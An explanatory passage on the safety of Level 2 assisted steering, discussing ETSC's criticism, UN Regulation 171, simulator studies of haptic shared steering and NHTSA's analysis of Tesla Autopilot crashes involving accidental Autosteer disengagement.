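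ETSC objects to asking drivers to supervise for long periods and then act in an instant. Responding to later rules that extend what Level 2 systems may do, its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, calls this "a recipe for disaster" in ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. ETSC's *Briefing* warns that drivers of such systems become overconfident, pay less attention and react more slowly in emergencies. ETSC is a party to the dispute, since it campaigns on road safety and helped draft the proposals on handovers.

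The introduction to Regulation 171 accepts much of this argument. It warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less, and that the monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged in driving. The remaining disagreement is over whether warnings and limits on the steering compensate well enough for these problems. That depends on how often systems fail suddenly, which cannot be determined from the regulation's time limits or ETSC's general argument.

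Gradual failures are easier for the driver to handle. The regulation requires a system that detects a fault to tell the driver and, if it is safe, to reduce its assistance gradually. The system must also inform her with appropriate lead time when it detects that it is approaching one of its limits. The regulation also allows for limits that the system cannot detect, but the manufacturer must document these and justify why they do not make the system unsafe. Reaching such a limit can be a silent failure for the driver, in which the steering becomes wrong or stops without any signal.

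### Does shared steering help when it fails?

One criticism of haptic guidance is that steadier lane keeping and lower workload in routine driving do not show that it is safe. Its safety depends on how drivers cope when they disagree with the automation, when the force on the wheel is misleading, or when that force suddenly stops.

The criticism draws on research into how well skills learned with assistance carry over to work without it. Continuous guidance may have an aftereffect, in which the driver keeps steering as if the help were still there. Suppose a bend requires 3 Nm of steering torque and the motor has been supplying 2 Nm of it. If the motor stops and the driver applies only her usual 1 Nm, the car runs wide. Over time, she may also lose some of the skill she needs to drive without guidance. Critics therefore want the system to stay inactive in ordinary driving and to warn or assist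 only when the car goes beyond an acceptable limit.

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter tested this alternative with 32 people in a driving simulator. The participants drove without guidance, with continuous guidance at two strengths, and with two versions that acted only when the car was more than half a metre from the lane centre. Towards the end of each drive, the guidance switched off without warning.

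Both continuous versions produced short aftereffects, while the two that acted only outside the half-metre band produced none. All four prevented sideways errors of more than 0.7 metres while they were working, and the continuous versions kept the car closer to the centre. Drivers also preferred the weaker continuous version to the simpler of the two that acted only outside the band, and reacted faster with it in a secondary task.

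The result confirms the mechanism behind the criticism but not its most serious consequence. A short aftereffect could still matter if the guidance stopped at the entrance to a sharp bend. But one simulator session cannot show whether drivers lose skill over months, and suddenly losing help is different from having guidance that pulls the wrong way.

Haptic guidance that pulls the wrong way looks more harmful. Drivers in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment hit more obstacles with the soft spring than when driving manually, which counts clearly against the guidance.

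Defenders of shared control can answer that without it, the driver of a highly automated car would be watching the automation steer, not steering alone. In a small experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, when the automation missed an obstacle, drivers made the correction more slowly when sharing the wheel than when steering alone, but faster than when they had to press a button first.

Completely silent failures need a different test, because a driver has to realise that nobody is steering before she can respond. A visual task slows her recovery, as in the experiment Merat and Louw describe. Keeping a hand on the wheel might help her feel the loss of steering, but it would help little on a straight road, where the motor applies little torque. With shared steering, she is therefore most likely to notice a failure in a bend, where she also has the least room to correct it.

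Limiting the guidance to large deviations avoids constant dependence, but it may steer a driver back when she has moved over on purpose. The critics are right that continuous guidance needs testing when the automation fails, but their alternative also needs testing when drivers leave the lane deliberately. The evidence so far supports weak guidance that a driver can easily overpower, but not the claim that such guidance makes her safer when the automation is wrong.

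### Accidental disengagement in American crash records

The American road safety agency NHTSA has examined both accidental disengagement and resistance to the driver's steering. In April 2024 it closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system whose lane-centring function is called Autosteer. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use, and set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, fault by another vehicle or evidence that Autopilot was off.

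NHTSA sorted the remaining 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver's inputs had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer. These 111, nearly a quarter of the crashes the agency considered relevant, are examples of the fourth case, the unintended input.

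The investigators also found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and Autosteer switched off when a driver tried to adjust the car's course. Other Level 2 systems they tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it without further action. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

NHTSA's findings concern the crashes as a group and do not establish who was legally to blame for any one of them. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled more than two million cars to add warnings and controls against misuse. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether that remedy was adequate. The 111 crashes are also not enough to calculate how often accidental disengagement leads to a crash, because NHTSA did not report how often drivers disengaged Autosteer by accident and noticed in time.

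Raising the threshold alone would prevent some accidental disengagements but make the wheel resist deliberate corrections more. Lane centring that yields to the driver and then resumes, as in the other cars NHTSA tested, can keep the threshold low without leaving the steering unattended after an accidental knock to the wheel.
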